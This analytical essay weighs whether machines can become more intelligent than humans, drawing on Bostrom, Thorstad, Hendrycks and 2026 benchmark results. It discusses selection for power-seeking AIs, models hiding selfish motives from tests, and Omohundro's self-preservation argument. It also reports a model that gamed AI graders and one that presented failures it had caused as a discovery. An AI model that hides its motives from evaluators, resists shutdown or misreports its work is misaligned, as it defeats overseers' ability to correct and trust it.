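A chemist who spends 90% of her time thinking and 10% waiting for reactions would get less than ten times as much done if she thought ten million times as fast. Robots are also limited by more than thinking speed. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model needed a median of 16.6 minutes to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms. New control software cut this to 4 minutes without changing the model. Most of the delay had come from how the model and the arms worked together.

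Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits, far less than a cheap phone, but that estimate is based on what people can recall in tests. The connections between neurons may hold much more. The comparisons between neurons and chips show that the materials allow faster and larger minds, but engineers still have to find designs that take advantage of them.

### A space of minds

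Minds can differ in more than speed and quality. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested that researchers compare many kinds of system, including animals, people and machines, by what each can do and how it works inside, instead of looking for one line between things that have minds and things that do not. He expected to find a space with many gaps rather than a single boundary or a smooth gradient. For example, an animal either has some way of remembering its past decisions or has none, and gaining one could change many of its abilities together.

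Yudkowsky used a similar picture in 2008 to warn against generalizing from people to all minds. A trillion bits could describe up to 2<sup>1,000,000,000,000</sup> different minds, and a claim about every possible mind is false if even one of them is an exception. This is a good reason to distrust such claims, but it doesn't show what engineers are likely to build. Most strings of a trillion bits describe nothing that thinks, and developers don't choose among the rest at random. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they probably resemble people more than a random mind would.

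On this view, all human minds lie in one small region of the range of possible minds. Bostrom writes that the gap between a dull and a clever person may look large to us, but that the two have "nearly indistinguishable minds". Sexual reproduction supports this claim. Suppose a new mental ability needed six genes to work together, and one person in ten carried each gene. Only one in a million would inherit all six, so selection could hardly improve the combination. Complicated mental machinery can evolve only if almost everybody has nearly all its parts, so people differ mainly in how well the same parts work.

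Yudkowsky concluded that on a line from mice to minds far above ours, a village idiot and Einstein would be at almost the same point. A machine that improved steadily along that line would quickly go from below the dullest person to above the cleverest. But minds with nearly the same design can achieve very different things, and even a modest fall in average ability would leave far fewer people capable of important inventions. Bostrom's remark is convincing about how minds are built, but it doesn't show that differences between people are unimportant.

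It also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which may not be true. Suppose that minds have ten abilities that vary independently. If we compare two such minds, the chance that either one is better at all ten is 1 in 512. In nearly every other case, which one is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give each ability.

Real abilities tend to go together, which makes clear rankings more common. The claim that minds could be more intelligent than ours also doesn't require a scale. A mind that equalled the best people at everything and beat them at something would be more intelligent than us on any reasonable measure, and the objection doesn't rule out such a mind. The objection does undermine claims about minds "a thousand times more intelligent" than ours, since those require units that nobody has defined.

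### Whether extra intelligence brings falling returns

Many people who expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans also expect this to happen quickly, because more intelligent machines would be better at designing their successors. Chalmers supports this with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He discusses the possibility of machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they could then improve fast enough, for long enough, to get that far.

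Bostrom describes the rate of improvement with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of improvement takes. Suppose a machine does all the design work itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If it starts at one unit and at first gains half a unit a year, the time it needs to become a thousand times as intelligent depends almost entirely on recalcitrance:

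| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Units gained per year | Time to reach 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion to 1/*I* | *I*<sup>2</sup>/2 | 2 years |
| stays the same | *I*/2 | 14 years |
| rises in proportion to *I* | 1/2 | 2,000 years |
| rises in proportion to *I*<sup>2</sup> | 1/(2*I*) | 1 million years |

In Bostrom's own example, recalcitrance falls, as in the first row, but human developers also contribute. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold just before 18 months, when the equation makes it infinite. He based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, and assumed that the effort behind each doubling had stayed roughly constant.

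Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make as research advances. According to economists he cites, research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace of improvement only by spending far more on it. Other fields show similar declines. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Better researchers might make more discoveries, but the ones that remain are still harder to make.

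He also argues that ability grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose by roughly equal amounts each year.

Whether such gains look slow depends on the scale. On chess's Elo rating scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad challenges his opponents to find a measure of ability that grows exponentially, and they could offer these odds. He could fairly reply that the odds of winning at chess do not measure intelligence either.

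Another candidate is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. The evaluation group METR has charted rapid growth in this length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that these charts rely on clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. He reports that in real work inside OpenAI, the length grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations had predicted.

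Thorstad also questions Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers notes that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and producing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

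Thorstad argues persuasively that nobody has shown recalcitrance will fall. AI has improved faster than many forecasters expected since he wrote, but developers have also used far more money and computing power, so fast progress doesn't prove that each improvement has become easier to find.

Falling returns alone do not impose a ceiling. If the first round of improvement adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 20. If each round instead adds 10 points divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 rounds to reach 100. Thorstad doesn't claim that much more intelligent machines are impossible. His objection therefore doesn't undermine the inference from evolution, but it removes much of the confidence that such machines would follow soon after human-level ones.

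### One person or a whole civilization

"Above us" can mean above one person or above everything people achieve together. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a book chapter, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that humanity is already collectively superintelligent and that individuals are "only smart-ish". A typical city dweller cannot hunt, prove theorems or explain how a flush toilet works. In one experiment, most people, including some who often cycled, could not correctly draw where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go.

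Agüera y Arcas sees AI as part of a series of major evolutionary transitions, in which smaller units join to form a larger one that can reproduce only as a whole, as cells did when they formed animals. The units specialize, and the whole gains new ways to store and pass on information. He thinks cities and industry bound people together similarly, and that AI now adds a new partner. Because a language model learns from what millions of people have written, he regards it as a compressed form of their collective intelligence, not as something alien to it.

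This agrees with the evidence on cumulative culture, and it sets a higher standard for machines. A machine that outperforms any single engineer is still far from outperforming the civilization that trains engineers, makes their tools and corrects their mistakes. Bostrom can accept this, because collective superintelligence, as he defines it, is a matter of degree, and human societies already have some of it.

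If people owe most of their power to learning from one another, machines could become more powerful still, because they can pass on what they learn more easily. Raising and educating an engineer takes about 20 years, whereas developers can copy a trained model as many times as they have computers to run it, and some kinds of AI might share memories directly. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may not correct one another as well as a million different people would.

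### What more intelligent minds would want

If a more intelligent mind had the drives of an evolved animal, it might treat us as we have treated gorillas. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* (2023) that AI systems may well acquire such drives. They meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the systems differ from one another, new versions inherit features of old ones, and competition between companies and between armies determines which survive. Because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, Hendrycks expects AIs that deceive people and seek power to spread at the expense of others.

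Selection among machines could also be very fast. A variant that leaves 10% more copies in each generation needs about 96 generations to go from 1% to 99% of a population. That would take about 2,400 years in people and about three months in programs that copied themselves once a day.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind, rather than guided by people. Breeders usually kill a dog that attacks people, or stop it from having puppies, so most breeds have become friendly and obedient. Boudry and Friederich count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and they consider AI systems domesticated in this sense. Developers built GPT-5 and decided to release it; GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild.

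*The Selfish Machine* also argues that competition between companies need not favour dangerous machines. In a shorter version, Boudry gives the example of airlines, which compete fiercely but have become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash. This pressure from customers works best when they can see the danger and suffer from it themselves. It offers less protection against harms that fall on other people or stay hidden for years.

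The two philosophers acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety either. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems that are good at killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AIs would become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for money and computers.

A clever model might understand what its developers were looking for and hide its real motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that a model would do this only if it already had selfish motives, so such deception cannot explain where those motives come from. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if selfishness built up over many generations without developers noticing.

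Their answer is correct about origins, but selection could still affect which selfish models remain. Suppose that, by accident, 100 models are openly selfish and 100 hide it, and that tests catch 90% of the open ones and 10% of the hidden ones. After one round of removing the models that were caught, 10 open and 90 hidden ones are left. The number of selfish models has halved, but the share that hide it has risen from 50% to 90%.

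Developers also select for what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. TheZvi's review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds the model very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, even when that might not be what the user intended. This looks like a correlated response, in which training for high scores also strengthens a habit that nobody chose. The habit differs from both a wild animal's selfishness and a well-bred dog's obedience.

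Dangerous motives might also arise without evolution. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a capable machine would tend to protect itself unless its designers prevented this. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside. They make a good case that more intelligent minds need not share the motives of evolved animals, but to show that such minds would be safe, they would also need to answer Omohundro.

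### Mathematics beyond the human record

By late 2026, AI systems had provided more direct evidence than evolution can about whether human performance is a ceiling. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and bears on how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating considers vastly more important.

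Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Claude solved it in about six weeks. Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. We therefore no longer need the argument from evolution to establish that even the combined efforts of generations of mathematicians had not reached the limit of what minds can do in this field.

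However, people deserve some of the credit for the result. Claude learned from human mathematics, a mathematician guided it, and other people had written the software that checked the proof. Agüera y Arcas could reasonably describe the whole effort as the work of humanity's collective intelligence, with Claude as a powerful new member.

It is also unclear which of Bostrom's three forms the proof illustrates. In October, OpenAI had announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Keating found that it used many ideas people had already toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. Combining known ideas in this way resembles speed and a very large memory. He thinks the proof of the full hypothesis has completely different ingredients, which might point to a difference in quality. James Maynard, also a mathematician at Oxford,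 thinks it is too early to judge how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

The proof's length is a poor guide to whether people can understand it. Claude's explanation in ordinary language filled more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. But TheZvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and people may yet come to understand the argument. If they do, the proof will be an example of something people could follow but had not managed to find.

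### Ordinary work below the human standard

In the same month, the best models failed at much less famous work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI does regularly, and graded their work by the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

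*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which reports an earlier round of the same tests, explains that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to the model. At 65%, somebody still has to find and correct the mistakes. The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures, which its own limit had caused, as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

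The finding that no model passed any task is a little less damning than it sounds. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. If researchers remove tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always look hard. Epoch is also a single organization doing a particular kind of research.

A broader test shows a similar pattern, though with very fast improvement. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance jobs, such as designing logos, analysing data and drawing up plans for buildings. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and that a model succeeds only if its work is at least as good. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), the jobs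 took people 29 hours on average. The best model completed 2.5% of them in October 2025 and 41.3% in November 2026. Models had the most trouble with jobs where many files had to fit together, such as a three-dimensional model of a house.

The contrasts are even sharper in physical tasks. In the simulated robot tests that Laurente-Ticong describes, GPT-6.2 Astra completed every attempt to play a toy piano, but neither it nor the other eight models got any laundry into the washing machine.

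### Humans and machines on one line

On a single scale of intelligence, AI would rank far above us if judged by the Riemann proof but below a child if judged by doing laundry. Ethan Mollick calls this "Jagged AGI". In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes a model that turned a small keyboard into a games console without instructions but did much worse than people at parts of many tasks.

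Researchers can always combine different abilities into one score, but the method they choose may determine the result. Suppose that a typical person scores 1 in both mathematics and judgement, and that a machine scores 100 in mathematics and 0.5 in judgement. The ordinary average makes the machine about 50 times as able as the person. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, makes it about 7 times as able. If only its weakest ability counts, the machine is half as able as the person.

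Existing rankings of AI models have the same weakness. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with it on the index, despite the 17-point gap between them on Epoch's own work. Even two models built in similar ways can rank differently on different tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Humans and machines differ far more than these two models do, so any overall ranking of humans and machines depends even more on the choice of tests.

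The combination that makes sense depends on the work. If someone else can make up for a machine's weaknesses, its greatest strength matters most. Alpöge chose the direction of the research, and Lean caught any false step, so Claude's strength in mathematics was enough. But a machine that must do the whole job alone can have its result ruined by one weak ability. In Epoch's tests, a model had to gather the background, plan the work, carry it out and recognize when something had gone wrong. This difference in the work probably explains part of the contrast between the two results.

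Bostrom separates intelligence from wisdom, which he describes as the ability to get the important things approximately right. TheZvi draws the same distinction about GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but has trouble identifying what its user wants. Much of the human advantage in late 2026 seems to be in this kind of judgement, which is hard to train because it is hard to grade.

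If a machine's abilities are uneven, its weaker ones determine when it reaches human level, because Shulman and Bostrom's definition requires it to match people in virtually all tasks of interest. By then its stronger abilities may be far beyond ours, as they already are in parts of mathematics. There may therefore never be a period in which machines are about as intelligent as people in general. Agüera y Arcas goes further and sees no principled place to draw a threshold, since the models already handle an unlimited variety of tasks and keep getting better at them.

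AI models may improve in the areas where they are now weak. The number of freelance jobs that the best model could complete rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months, and these jobs include many that no computer can grade. That pace cannot last, because another such rise would put the score far above 100%, and the remaining jobs may be the hardest. Still, engineers have more reason to treat today's gaps as unfinished work than as signs of a limit, because people already have the missing abilities, which shows that they are possible.
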